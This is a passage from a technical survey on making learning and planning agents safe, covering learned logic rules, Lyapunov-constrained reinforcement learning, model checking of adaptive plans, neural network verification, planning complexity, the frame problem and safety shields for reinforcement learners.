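The softbot needed no theory of why the deletions did harm, but its rule is only a guess from seven cases. If the examples had not included scratch.tmp, FOIL would have stopped after one condition, and the softbot would refuse to delete its own scratch files. Other gaps in the examples are more dangerous. If the three lost files had all been documents and the four files deleted without harm had not, FOIL could have learned to protect only documents, and the softbot would go on deleting photographs that had no backup.

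Readable rules help because an owner who sees a rule that protects documents may notice that it doesn't cover photographs. A study with only 16 participants offers some evidence that people can use such rules to make predictions. Reading a learned logic program let them work out a concept that they could not infer for themselves, although more complex programs helped less.

If nobody spots the gap in the agent's rules, the agent has to find it by making mistakes. Alonso and colleagues describe agents that compute a new rule after wrongly predicting the outcomes of a certain number of actions. If those actions delete the owner's files, the files are lost before the agent learns the rule, just as with a reinforcement learner.

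### Learned rules that made a planner worse

Huang and colleagues used their version of FOIL to speed up a planner called Blackbox. They gave it ten or fewer practice problems in each domain. Actions that appeared in the best plans served as examples of what to do, and actions that were possible but unused served as examples of what to avoid. In a domain about delivering packages, the program learned a rule equivalent to this one, for a package o with destination l, an airplane p and an airport a:

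destination(o, l) ∧ ¬same.city(a, l) → reject unload(o, p, a)

This rule forbids unloading a package at an airport outside its destination city. The program learned 11 rules for this domain in about 23 seconds. With them, Blackbox took 11 seconds to solve a delivery problem that it had previously failed to solve in two hours. The time to solve a hard problem in another domain fell from 2,132 seconds to 37.

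Huang and colleagues warned that a program given too few examples could learn rules that exclude every solution to a problem, though this did not happen in their tests. The unloading rule is sensible if any airplane can fly anywhere, but it would exclude every solution if airplanes had fixed routes and a package had to change planes at a hub.

Another paper at the 2002 symposium, *Safe Learning Agents*, tested Blackbox when it had to use its new rules almost immediately. The paper counts an agent as safe if users can predict how learning will affect it, and notes that people expect an agent that has learned to still solve every problem it could solve before. An agent can try to meet this expectation by learning in a sandbox, away from its real work, but some agents have to use what they learn sooner. Blackbox solved far fewer problems when it learned incrementally.

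The way the system tests its rules may explain part of the fall. Huang and colleagues' program discards a rule if a new plan contradicts it. But a planner that follows its rules while searching will never produce a plan that contradicts them, so a false rule can remain indefinitely.

Failing to find a plan is not always harmful, because doing nothing may be quite safe. The experiment therefore counts more against the claim that logical rules make learned behaviour predictable than against the claim that they make it safe. A person can understand each of the 11 rules and still not see which problems they jointly make unsolvable.

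The remedies rely on testing the rules as well as reading them. *COMPOSER* describes a program that gathers statistics on each candidate rule, discards those that clearly make the planner worse and adopts the one that helps most. A rule that helps on average could still prevent the planner from solving a rare problem. Miller, Massey and Gardner, in *Safe Adaptation in an Automotive Vehicle*, planned to run old and new versions side by side in a Motorola system that warns distracted drivers. Their system would write its learned rules in the same formal language as its safety constraints, prove whichever constraints it could, and monitor the rest on the road. This is an advantage of learning in logic, because the rules don't have to be translated before they can be used in a proof. However, the project was only beginning, and Miller and colleagues had not settled how much experience would justify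 trusting a new version to run on its own.

### Learning among safe controllers

Perkins and Barto showed at the same symposium that a reinforcement learner can be safe even if nobody understands what it has learned. Their learner only switches between controllers that are safe to use in any order.

The proof uses a Lyapunov function L, which is positive everywhere outside a target set T. If every available action either takes the system into T or lowers L by at least a fixed amount Δ, then a system starting in state s must reach T within L(s)/Δ steps, rounded up. Otherwise L would fall to zero or below while the system was still outside T. Until the system reaches T, L never rises above its starting value. The proof holds however the learner chooses among the available actions, including during random exploration or under a badly trained policy.

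Perkins and Barto tested the idea on a simulated pendulum whose motor was too weak to lift it directly. The learner had to swing it back and forth to build up energy, then balance it upright. They designed two controllers that always add energy, and compared four sets of choices. With an "energy cap", the motor stopped driving the pendulum once it had just enough energy to swing upright. Each set had 25 runs of 20,000 practice trials, with a test after each trial and a time limit of 900 seconds.

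| What the learner could use | First ten tests that succeeded | Average time in last 1,000 tests | Longest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the energy-adding controllers, with energy cap | 100% | 21.0 s | 35.2 s |
| Energy-adding and constant-force controllers, with energy cap | 96.0% | 19.8 s | Timed out |
| Only constant-force controllers, with energy cap | 82.4% | 19.5 s | Timed out |
| Constant-force and balancing controllers, no energy cap | 50.4% | 18.7 s | Timed out |

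The fully constrained learner never failed, but it ended up about 12% slower than the least constrained one. The fastest technique pushes against the pendulum's motion near the end of a swing to turn it round quickly. This briefly removes energy, so the fully constrained learner could not do it.

The guarantee of reaching the top accounted for most of that lost time. Perkins and Barto treat the energy cap as a safety limit because too much energy could damage equipment. The cap held in three of the four experiments. The learner with only constant-force controllers stayed within it and still averaged 19.5 seconds.

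Random exploration also helped. When the learner had both energy-adding and constant-force controllers, during practice it chose between them at random a tenth of the time. This ensured some chance of adding energy at every step, and no practice trial lasted longer than 81 seconds. In the tests, which had no random choices, some policies kept the pendulum swinging until time ran out.

These results refute the claim that reinforcement learning cannot produce safe agents, at least if "safe" means that no run ends in harm. But the method does not make the learner's choices predictable, and it requires somebody to find a suitable Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls steadily as the agent acts. Perkins and Barto admit that finding one can be difficult. The method suits tasks that involve bringing a system to some condition and keeping it there. For other tasks, such as a softbot tidying a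 disk, there is no obvious quantity to use.

### Limiting what an agent can learn

Bryson and Hauser attribute the danger to unlimited learning of any kind. They note that animals learn selectively. Pigeons can learn to peck for food and to flap their wings to avoid a shock, but they cannot learn the reverse pairings. Cotton-top tamarin monkeys wrongly expect food dropped into an upright S-shaped tube to land directly below the opening. They correctly predict where the food will go when the tube lies flat, but cannot apply what they learned there to the upright tube. Bryson and Hauser suggest that such failures may help by protecting reliable behaviour from misleading experience.

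Bryson and Hauser's design for artificial agents has separate modules, each with its own actions and memory. A navigation module might learn a map, while a grasping module might learn how the arm's motors wear. When the modules want incompatible actions, a reactive plan written by the designer chooses between them. Learning cannot change this plan, and Bryson and Hauser say this limits the damage that learning can do to critical control.

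Restricting what an agent can learn also lets the designer check the results in advance. If a module can learn only one of five settings, the designer can test all five before releasing the agent. With several such modules, the designer also has to show that they do not affect one another, or else test every combination of settings.

Bryson and Hauser accept that their agents, like the tamarins, will sometimes miss useful behaviour. They were describing a research programme that had no results yet, and they planned to loosen the restrictions so that agents could learn new priorities and add modules. Their argument supports limiting learning but favours neither logic nor rewards, because an ILP program without limits could overwrite a good rule as easily as a reinforcement learner could.

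### Checking the plan again after learning

A designer who cannot test every result of learning in advance can have the agent check each change as it happens. Gordon (2000) developed this approach in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, in response to Weld and Etzioni's call for agents that obey Asimov's First Law.

Gordon's agents follow finite-state plans. Each plan has a few states, such as "collecting" and "delivering", and rules for moving between them in response to what the agent and others do. A model checker verifies the plans before the agents start work. When an agent changes its plan, the checker runs again, and if it finds a violation, the agent repairs the plan or tries a different change.

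In Gordon's example, a distant rover passes samples to an intermediate rover, I, which takes them to a lander, L. One of the required properties is

□¬(I-deliver ∧ L-transmit)

so the rover never delivers while the lander is transmitting to Earth. Suppose the lander's transmitter breaks and the lander deletes the transmit action from its plan. No new check is necessary, because the deletion only removes possible sequences of actions, and every sequence that remains was already acceptable. Adding an action can create new sequences, so it may require a check. Gordon proved which kinds of change are always harmless and wrote faster checking methods for others. One was up to half a billion times as fast as checking from scratch.

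The plans change through evolutionary learning, which tries alterations without reasoning about why they should work. Safety comes entirely from the check, so behaviour can again be provably safe even though the learning method is not logical.

Gordon also doubted that rules are the best form for a plan that needs verification, because they interact in complex ways that make them "very hard to verify". She cited a personal communication from the developers of Soar, an AI system built on symbolic rules, that even chunking, a simple learning mechanism closely related to explanation-based learning, could make Soar substantially less predictable. This was not an experimental result, but it fits what happened to Blackbox.

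Each extra agent multiplies the number of joint states to check, as with interacting behaviours. Perkins and Barto questioned whether model checking would work where positions and speeds vary continuously. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* later addressed that case. Its updates change the equations of motion, the control software and the safety proof together, so that the proof still holds after the agent revises its model.

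### Checking a neural network

Many reinforcement learners now store their policies in neural networks, which are much harder to inspect than Gordon's plans. A network's units often compute max(0, x), where x is a weighted sum of inputs, so a unit is off when x is negative and on when x is positive.

Take the cart from the section on safe sets, moving at speed 3. It may hold its speed only if it has at least 6 cells left, and otherwise it must brake. Suppose that a trained network takes the distance d and computes

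A = max(0, d − 1), B = max(0, d − 3), C = max(0, d − 5)

The cart holds its speed if the score, A − B + C, is at least 3, and otherwise brakes. To prove that it brakes in time, the designer has to show that the score stays below 3 whenever d is between 0 and 5.

A quick method bounds each unit separately. Over this range, A is at most 4, B is at least 0 and C is 0, so the score is at most 4. This bound is too loose to prove that the network is safe. An exact method checks the cases where B is off and where B is on. If B is off, d is at most 3 and the score is at most 2. If B is on, the score is (d − 1) − (d − 3), which is exactly 2. The cart therefore always brakes in time at speed 3.

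A network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, so 30 units can produce more than a billion cases. Good solvers skip most of them, but the problem is NP-complete, and no known method is fast on every network. Large language models have millions of units, whereas around 2021 exact methods could handle networks with thousands and approximate methods could handle about 100,000.

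Checking a logic program against a specification is also NP-hard, but in practice it is often easy. The checker adds the negation of the desired property to the program and looks for a contradiction. People can also repair a logic program by adding or removing a rule, whereas retraining a network to fix one fault may change its behaviour elsewhere.

ILP's larger drawback is that it works best on data that already comes as neat symbols, such as lists of files and their properties, and struggles with camera images. Deep learning has overtaken it even in fields where it once did well, including chemistry and protein structure prediction. Camera images also make it hard to verify a network that uses them to control a car, because nobody can write an exact formula for all the images that contain a pedestrian.

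Researchers have recently tried to get some of the benefits of proof while still using neural networks. In *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning*, Gill and Constantiescu (2025) have the learner find a Lyapunov function along with its policy, so that an engineer does not have to design one. Their method improved the performance of two standard learning algorithms in simulations of a pendulum and a quadrotor. But a learned function proves stability only if it has the required properties in every relevant state, and simulations visit only some of those states. Proving that the properties hold in the others requires a check like the one for the cart.

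Researchers can also extract readable rules from a network after training. *Testing and Improving RL Policies via Rule Learning* (2026) presents LEGIBLE, a system that finds rules describing which decisions a policy makes and which it avoids. LEGIBLE uses domain knowledge to generalize these rules, then tests whether forcing the policy to follow the general versions improves performance. For instance, if a robot reliably stops for obstacles on its left, LEGIBLE might try the same rule on the right. An improvement would mean the original policy had a weakness. The extracted rules describe only part of the policy, so reading them cannot show that the rest is safe.

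Other researchers also learn in logic from the start, but they learn what actions do instead of which ones to choose. A planner needs this knowledge to foresee harm. *Online Learning of Numeric Action Models for Planning* (Mordoch, Benyamin and colleagues, 2026) presents NOAM, a program that keeps two such models, a cautious one and an optimistic one for exploring. The models it learned were good enough to solve most problems in several standard test domains. In this research, however, a model is "safe" if its plans can be carried out and reach their goals, even if they do damage along the way. NOAM also learns partly from actions that fail, so where failures hurt people, its exploration would need the same protection as a reinforcement learner's.

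## What logical deliberation costs and how it fails

A deliberative agent has to reason before it acts, whether people wrote its rules or it learned them. This takes time, and correct reasoning is little protection if its premises are false. Reactive agents share several of these problems.

### Stopping in time

Suppose a robot moving at speed v senses an obstacle ahead. If it takes t seconds to decide to brake, it travels a distance vt before it starts braking. If the brakes then reduce its speed by b every second, it stops after another v/b seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it covers a further v²/2b. Its total stopping distance is therefore

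vt + v²/2b

A robot moving at 2 m/s with a braking deceleration of b = 2 m/s² travels 1 metre while braking. A reflex that takes 0.1 seconds adds 0.2 metres, so the robot needs 1.2 metres to stop. Deliberating for 1.5 seconds adds 3 metres, so it needs 4 metres. If a box falls from a shelf 2 metres ahead, the reactive robot stops in time, but the deliberative one hits the box before it finishes deliberating.

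The same formula applies to a reactive robot, and a slow camera or a very large neural network can also increase its t. A deliberative robot can compensate for its delay by driving more slowly. To stop within 1.2 metres after 1.5 seconds of reasoning, it must drive at no more than about 0.7 m/s. This keeps it safe as long as its reasoning time has a known limit and nothing is moving towards it. Slowing down is a poor solution on a motorway, where every second of reasoning at 100 km/h adds 28 metres to the stopping distance.

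Another solution is to plan ahead of time. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) describes a planner that has language models write programs for a whole class of problems. It scores the programs on practice problems and can then run the chosen one as a reactive controller. This removes the delay, but a reactive controller can't work out a response to a new prohibition while it runs.

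Designers can also use reasoning that the agent can interrupt. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) uses a version of the planner Fast Downward that finds a first plan and spends the remaining time improving it, up to a limit of 600 seconds. A robot that has to act early can use the best plan so far. But until the planner finds its first plan, the robot has nothing to carry out, so it also needs a rule for when to stop waiting. If an obstacle is D metres away, the robot must start to brake within

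(D − v²/2b)/v

seconds. At 2 m/s and 10 metres from the obstacle, it can think for 4.5 seconds. The rule that makes it brake at that point can be purely reactive.

Early robots had no good answer to this problem. According to Harper, who relies on an account by Brooks, some robots of the 1960s and 1970s acted on outdated plans, while others stood still in changing surroundings because they kept revising their world models and replanning. Harper accepted that newer processors would do much better at the same tasks, but pointed out that the tasks had also become more demanding, since engineers now wanted to automate cars.

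### How hard planning is

Faster processors may not be enough, because the work of planning can grow far more quickly than the size of the problem. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) analyses STRIPS, a simple planning language in which each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent takes it, and postconditions, which hold afterwards. The planner knows the initial state exactly, and the result of every action is certain.

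Even so, deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete. A problem is in PSPACE if a program can solve it using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in PSPACE, and a fast method for solving any one of them could be used to solve every problem in PSPACE quickly.

Bylander's procedure needs little memory but can take an enormous amount of time. To find out whether a plan of at most 1,000 steps leads from state A to state B, it tries every possible halfway state, checking whether one plan of at most 500 steps leads there from A and another leads from there to B. It checks for each of these shorter plans by halving again, so after about ten rounds it only has to check single actions. It never has to store more than a few states at once. But a world described by 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion states,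 and the procedure may have to try all of them as halfway points in every round.

Other methods are faster. Helmert (2009) explains in *Computational complexity of classical planning* that a planner can find a plan in time that grows as a fixed power of the number of states. The difficulty remains, because each additional fact can double the number of states.

Simplifying the actions does not necessarily make planning easier. Bylander proved that planning remains PSPACE-complete when each action has at most two preconditions and two postconditions. When the limit is one of each, its exact complexity is still unknown. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) reports a problem of this kind with only six facts whose shortest plan has 39 actions. Proving that no six-fact problem of this kind needs a longer plan took about two weeks on one processor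 core.

Bylander noted that nobody had proved a quick method for PSPACE-complete problems impossible, and widely held assumptions about difficulty can be wrong. In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerned the puzzle with three conditions per clause that Jonsson and Bäckström used in their proof about universal plans. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category* that the new algorithm's running time grows roughly as exp(n/√log n), which is slower growth than the hypothesis allowed but still faster than any fixed power of n.

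Bylander points out that these results hold whether a planner is deliberative, reactive or interruptible, because the problem itself is hard. They are therefore no argument for reactive agents. A reactive agent that always reaches its goal needs somebody to solve the problem beforehand, and the solution may be too large to store. Its advantage is that the computation can take place while nobody is in danger.

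The best reply is that real tasks often have structure that makes planning easier. Bylander found that planning is quick if each action changes only one fact and its preconditions never require a fact to be false. A slightly modified version of the block-stacking problem meets these conditions. The robot can put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. This may take more moves than necessary, but the planner doesn't have to search for a clever order.

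The difficulty of planning varies widely in practice. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave planners 360 tasks, some with plans of more than 1,000 steps. The best conventional planner solved 234 of them but found no plan for the other 126 within the limit of 30 minutes per task. When such planners succeed, they typically finish within seconds on a single processor core.

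*SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used 96 problems meant to be very hard and allowed five minutes for each. One conventional planner solved 53 and another solved 20. The language model GPT-5.2 solved all 96 but took about 102 seconds on average. A robot moving at 2 m/s would travel about 200 metres in that time.

### When the proof does not finish

Planning can take a very long time, but the search must eventually end if the world has a fixed, finite list of objects. That guarantee is lost if actions can create new objects, as when a softbot creates files. Bylander cites a proof by Chapman, the designer of Blockhead, that planning in a language that allows this is undecidable, meaning that no program can determine for every problem whether a plan exists.

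First-order logic, which lets an agent reason about "every file" or "some patient", is undecidable too. A suitable program will eventually find a proof if one exists, but it may search forever if none does, and no method can always tell in advance which will happen. Suppose an agent has the rule "an action is safe now if it will be safe a minute from now". To prove that an action is safe, a simple prover checks whether it will be safe in one minute, then two, then three, and never reaches an answer. A designer can program the prover to recognise this pattern, but no prover can recognise every pattern that leads to an endless search.

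Competition results show roughly how long proofs take today. TPTP, a library of test problems for theorem provers, publishes results from the provers' annual world championship. TU Wien Informatics' *VAMPIRE Proves Itself* (2025) reports that the prover Vampire won all eight divisions that year. A separate contest, SMT-COMP, tests programs that decide whether a formula can be true. The table combines the championship results with those in SMT-COMP's *UF (Single Query Track)* (2025) and *UFDTLIRA (Single Query Track)* (2025), where the time limit was 20 minutes.

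| Problems | Program | Solved | Average time when it succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order theorems | Vampire 5.0 | 455 of 500 | 6.6 s |
| Challenge problems | Vampire 5.0 | 69 of 101 | 58 s |
| Formulas about unspecified functions | cvc5 | 1,158 of 2,857 | 204 s |
| Formulas that add arithmetic and data structures | cvc5 | 2,988 of 3,382 | 1.9 s |

In the third row, cvc5 ran out of time on all 1,699 problems it did not solve. A robot that needed answers to questions like these would still be waiting after 20 minutes in 59% of cases. However, a robot's questions may be much easier. Sutcliffe (2026), in *Proceedings of the 13th IJCAR ATP System Competition (CASC-J13)*, explains that the championship normally excludes problems that most provers can solve, and that provers solve most problems quickly and very few slowly. An agent could therefore often use a short time limit without losing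 many proofs.

The designer still has to decide what the agent does when time runs out. One option is to treat an action as permitted unless the agent proves it forbidden, as Wooldridge's theorem-proving agent does on its second pass through its list of actions. With a time limit, this is dangerous even if the rules are complete. If proving that an action is forbidden takes 11 seconds and the agent stops after 10, it may take the action.

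The other option is for the agent to refuse any action it has not proved permissible. This usually works for a softbot. If it can't prove in time that deleting a file is harmless, it leaves the file alone. The disk stays full, but the owner loses nothing and can deal with the problem later. But refusing is not always safe, even for a softbot. If the full disk belongs to a hospital's records system, refusing to free space may stop doctors from saving new test results.

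For a moving machine, doing nothing often has consequences. Suppose the cart from the earlier example is moving toward the edge at speed 5 with 12 cells left. It is in the safe set because it needs only 10 cells to brake. If it holds its speed for one step while a prover checks whether braking is permissible, it will have 7 cells left, too few to stop. Refusing to act is safe only if the agent would remain in a safe set while it waited. The cart should therefore brake when it has no answer, and once it has stopped, it can wait indefinitely.

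An aeroplane cannot stop in the air and wait, because it has to keep moving to stay up and its fuel is limited. If the agent flying it rejects every manoeuvre that it hasn't proved permissible, the aeroplane continues on its present course, perhaps towards another aircraft. Designers need to choose a fallback for each phase of flight, because circling may be reasonable at altitude but is impossible just after touchdown. They also need to show beforehand that each fallback is safe for long enough. At Warsaw, withholding the spoilers and reverse thrust until both landing gears were down was itself hazardous.

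A reactive agent does not have this problem while it runs, because it does not need to finish a proof before acting. Its designers may not finish a proof about it, for example if a model checker runs out of time or memory, but they can keep it switched off until they have an answer.

### A valid proof about the wrong world

A valid proof does not guarantee a true conclusion if its premises are false, and Harper describes how false premises arose in early robots. The robots worked fairly well in rooms with plain walls and simple blocks, but outdoors their own shadows often caused errors. A shadow on the ground changed the shape that a robot detected when it tried to classify an object from its image. The robot might classify the object correctly around noon, when shadows were short, but it was often badly wrong early or late in the day. As its classifications changed, objects seemed to appear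 and disappear, which made its world model even less consistent.

Harper compares these robots with a car that Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher, rode in at an automated highway demonstration. On a straight stretch closed to other traffic, the car suddenly turned left, and the safety driver had to grab the wheel. The driver explained that a shadow about four inches wide had confused the vision system. When the passengers asked about tunnels and overpasses, the driver said the team had not tackled that problem yet. Leveson served on the committee that later recommended ending the programme.

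Harper guessed that the car used a symbolic world model that could not keep up with the changing image, and he asked Leveson for details of the software. The incident is therefore weak evidence against deliberation. A reactive rule such as "steer towards the middle of the lane" would also fail if the vision system mistook a shadow for the edge of the lane.

He also cites a robot that collected soda cans in an office and reportedly had none of the older robots' problems. It was evidently Herbert, which Gat describes as very unreliable, so its reported success is not strong evidence for reactive designs either.

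A reactive agent without memory recovers from a false reading as soon as its sensors give a correct one. A deliberative agent may store the false belief, draw further conclusions from it and keep using them after the shadow has gone. But its model can also help it notice mistakes. If the model includes the fact that solid objects do not vanish, for example, the agent can question a reading in which one does.

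### The frame problem

Even an agent with perfect sensors has to predict what its actions will leave unchanged. The difficulty of doing this in logic is called the frame problem. Suppose a robot carries a cup from a table to a shelf. A person takes it for granted that the door is still closed and the walls are still white, but the robot cannot prove either if its only statement about moving the cup is that the cup ends up on the shelf.

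A designer could add a statement for every fact that each action leaves unchanged, but 100 actions and 1,000 facts might require nearly 100,000 statements. STRIPS instead treats every fact as unchanged unless the action's description lists it as changed. Weld and Etzioni's safe planner does much the same, so it needs a complete list of each action's effects.

This shortcut makes planning practical, but if an action's description omits an effect, the robot's model of the world becomes wrong. Suppose a robot pushes a table with a hot kettle on it towards a baby's cot, and its description of pushing a table mentions only the table. In its model, the table is now beside the cot but the kettle has not moved. Even if a constraint forbids moving hot things near the baby, the planner finds no violation.

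The designer can add the general rule that things on a table move with it. But general rules can leave it unclear what follows from an action. Suppose another rule is that the kettle must always be on the table, the stove or the floor, and the robot folds the table away. This rule implies that the kettle is now on the stove or the floor, but not which. Bylander's extended version of STRIPS avoids such ambiguity by ranking the facts in advance to determine which of them stay as they were. Each action then has a single predicted result, but the prediction is only as good as the ranking. A cautious agent would plan for both possibilities, as the designer of a safe set does.

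A reactive agent avoids much of this difficulty while it runs, because it can look for the kettle again before each action. When it uses memory instead, it has to rely on an assumption about what stays the same. The machine behind the closed door, for example, leaves its count of the workers inside unchanged until its sensor registers someone. And to prove any reactive agent safe, a designer needs a model that correctly describes what each action changes and what it doesn't.

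### Missing prohibitions

An agent can have a true model of the world and still do harm because nobody told it what to avoid. Fan and colleagues demonstrate this with a block-stacking robot that had to perform two operations in a particular order to prevent a collision. A conventional planner without this constraint produced a plan that reached the goal but put the operations in the wrong order. In simulation, the plan led to a position in which blocks would collide. Blocks collided when the researchers ran a sequence with the same fault on a small robot arm. A plan that satisfied the constraint completed the task safely.

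The planner had reasoned correctly about the problem it was given. A missing or incorrectly written prohibition can make a reactive design fail just as easily. If the designer of a safe set doesn't count colliding blocks as harmful, the resulting table will permit the collision.

A gap in the constraints may be worse for a planner in one way. A simple reactive agent repeats a limited set of responses, and its designers can test many of them. A planner searches for any sequence of actions that its constraints allow, including ones nobody has thought of, such as emptying a file that it is forbidden to delete. A table computed by a synthesis program can exploit gaps in the same way, so the danger comes from the search, not the logic.

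A planner is easier to correct, since one new constraint applies to every later plan. But someone must first notice that the constraint is missing, and by then the planner may have caused a permanent loss.

### Whether people can follow the reasoning

A large set of logical rules may be no easier to understand than a neural network, mainly because the rules interact. A set of 100 rules contains 4,950 pairs, and a set of 10,000 contains about 50 million. Defenders of deliberation say that people can inspect its rules, but as with Blackbox's 11 learned rules, an engineer could find every rule sensible and still not know what the agent will do when several apply at once.

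Harper thought symbolic reasoning might suit advisory systems, such as programs for medical diagnosis, because it can represent safety and risk explicitly and people can look for the causes of an unsafe decision. For machines that move, he expected systems built from separate reactive behaviours to be easier to analyse, because each module is simpler and the modules do not need to coordinate their timing. He offered this as an opinion, and it is doubtful for large systems, since separate behaviours can also interfere with one another.

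Proofs can make a deliberative agent easier to audit. An agent with 10,000 rules may use only six to justify a particular action, so an auditor can check whether those six are true without studying the rest. A neural network provides no comparable list of premises, and its output may depend on thousands of units at once.

The auditor must also be able to trust the proof. Provers contain bugs like other software, and one program at SMT-COMP in 2025 gave a wrong answer in the division with 3,382 problems. The theorem-proving championship tests its entrants with false statements, and any prover that "proves" one must be repaired or withdrawn. Sutcliffe adds that each step of a proof must list exactly the earlier statements it uses, so that other programs can check the proof's structure.

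The first contest for proof verifiers took place in 2026. TU Wien Informatics' *World Champions in Trustworthy Software & AI* (2026) describes VaLeaDate, a new tool for validating automatically generated proofs. Such programs can check proofs far too long for a person to read, but they cannot establish whether the premises are true.

A proof also explains only one decision. To predict what the agent will do in new situations, an auditor needs to know how all its rules interact, and may need a model checker or extensive tests. The same is true of a reactive agent with a very large table or neural network, which usually gives no reasons for its decisions.

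## Logical checks placed around a reactive agent

A designer can combine a policy that acts quickly with logic that people can audit. The policy proposes each action, and a separate logical component allows or blocks it. The policy can then be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the logical component is sound.

A shield is one such component. Researchers described shields for reactive systems in 2015 and by 2018 were using them to stop reinforcement learners from doing harm while exploring.

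### How a shield works

A shield for the cart on a track needs only the table from the cart's safe set. Suppose a trained network drives the cart and selects holding its speed at speed 3 with 5 cells left. The shield brakes instead, because the table allows holding that speed only with at least 6 cells left. If the cart starts in the safe set and the model is right, the cart stays on the track however badly the network has been trained.

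In many settings every action carries some risk, and a shield that tolerated none would block them all. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present TempestPy, a tool that builds shields for such settings. The procedure has five steps:

1. The designer writes a model that lists the possible states, the actions and the probability of each result. The model can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety.
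2. The designer specifies what must not happen and sets a threshold, the highest risk that an action may carry.
3. The tool calculates the risk of every action in every state and stores the results.
4. While the agent runs, a translation function turns each observation into a state of the model, and the shield looks up the stored risks.
5. The shield either removes the unsafe actions from the agent's options or lets the agent choose freely and replaces an unsafe choice with a fallback, such as braking.

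The risk of action a in state s is

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and m(s′) is the lowest probability of eventual harm that any policy could achieve from s′. If an action has a 10% chance of sliding the agent onto a tile where even the best policy leads to harm 20% of the time, and is otherwise harmless, its risk is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so a shield with a threshold of 0.01 blocks it. If every action is over the threshold, a shield that works by removing actions leaves only the least risky ones.

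Replacing unsafe actions after the agent chooses them works with any learning algorithm, but it can distort what the agent learns, because the agent sees the results of actions it did not choose. Removing unsafe actions before the agent chooses avoids this, but the algorithm must be able to accept a restricted list of actions.

Pranger and Könighofer tested shields in two small grid worlds. In one, the agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava. Shielded learners with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell in. A learner without a shield eventually earned reasonable rewards too, but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In the other, an opponent patrolled the grid, and the shield allowed no risk even if the opponent made the worst possible moves. The shielded learner soon reached its goal reliably, while the unshielded one never learned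 to avoid being caught.

A threshold above zero limits the risk of each action separately, so the total risk can still grow large over many actions. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of ending in lava and otherwise leaves the agent where it was, next to a safe exit. A shield with a threshold of 0.01 permits this action every time, and an agent that keeps taking it will almost certainly end up in the lava.

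*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving the agent a risk budget for the whole run. The shield tracks the remaining budget and allows only choices that fit within it. With a budget of 5%, the agent could take the same action five times, at a total risk of 4.9%. It would then have too little budget left to choose the action again with certainty.

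### Shields built from data

TempestPy requires the probability of each result, but designers often have only a record of past runs, and the frequencies in that record can be misleading. If a robot slips twice in 100 tries, the obvious estimate is 2%. But a surface on which it slips 5% of the time would produce two or fewer slips in about 12% of such 100-try tests. A shield that permits risks of up to 3% and uses the 2% estimate would then let the robot onto a surface it should avoid.

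Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead calculate a range for each probability, wide enough to contain the true value with high confidence. Their shield assumes the worst values in those ranges. In their experiments, learners with these shields stayed within the safety limit, while learners with shields built from single estimates sometimes exceeded it. More data narrows the ranges, so the shield blocks fewer harmless actions and the learner earns higher rewards. But the guarantee holds only with the chosen level of confidence, and only if the data come from the environment in which the agent will work.

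*ProSh* (2025) goes further and needs no model of the environment. Its guarantee depends on how accurate the estimates from a learned component, called a backup critic, are. The theory also covers only environments in which each action has only one possible result. If the critic is a neural network, someone still has to show that its estimates are accurate, which is the kind of difficulty shields were meant to remove.

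### Shields for noisy sensors

Even a shield with perfect probabilities depends on information about the agent's current state. If a sensor gives a 40% chance of an obstacle ahead, a shield that accepts only yes or no as input may treat this as "no" and let a car accelerate. In 2023, Yang and colleagues proposed probabilistic logic shields, which use the sensor's probabilities directly. These shields make safer actions more likely instead of blocking unsafe ones.

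Let π(a | s) be the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s. The shielded policy π⁺ is

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) / P(safe | s)

where P(safe | s, a) is the probability that the action is safe. The denominator is the policy's overall probability of acting safely, which is the sum of π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) over all the actions.

A short logic program supplies the safety probabilities. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the sensors give an 80% chance of an obstacle ahead, and under one rule, accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash 90% of the time. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.28. If the car's only other option is braking, which is always safe, and the original policy accelerates 60% of the time, that policy acts safely with probability 0.6 × 0.28 + 0.4 × 1, or 0.568.

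| Action | Original policy | Probability that it is safe | Shielded policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 60% | 28% | 30% |
| Brake | 40% | 100% | 70% |

The chance of a crash falls from 43% to 21%, but a shield that forced the agent to brake would have prevented the crash. Yang and colleagues prove that reweighting never makes a policy less safe according to the safety model. However, reweighting does not cap the risk. If the original policy is certain to accelerate, so is the shielded one. Their training method therefore adds a penalty that grows as the shielded policy's probability of acting safely falls.

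They compared this method with an unshielded learner and with a shield that rejects unsafe actions outright. The tests used two versions of each of three games, in which the agent had to avoid fires, avoid moving ghosts or keep a racing car off the grass. Each learner trained for 600,000 steps, with five repetitions. With noisy sensors, the new method committed 51.3% fewer violations than the unshielded learner and 24.5% fewer than the rejecting shield. It also earned slightly higher rewards than either. The sensors were over 99% accurate, so even a little noise made rounding harmful.

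In the racing game, the rejecting shield led to 18% more violations than having no shield, even with perfect sensors. Its sensors detected nearby grass but not the car's inertia. By the time the shield detected a problem, the car might already have been moving too fast to stay on the track. The probabilistic shield had the same sensors but let its learner take some risks and learn from the results, and it halved the number of violations.

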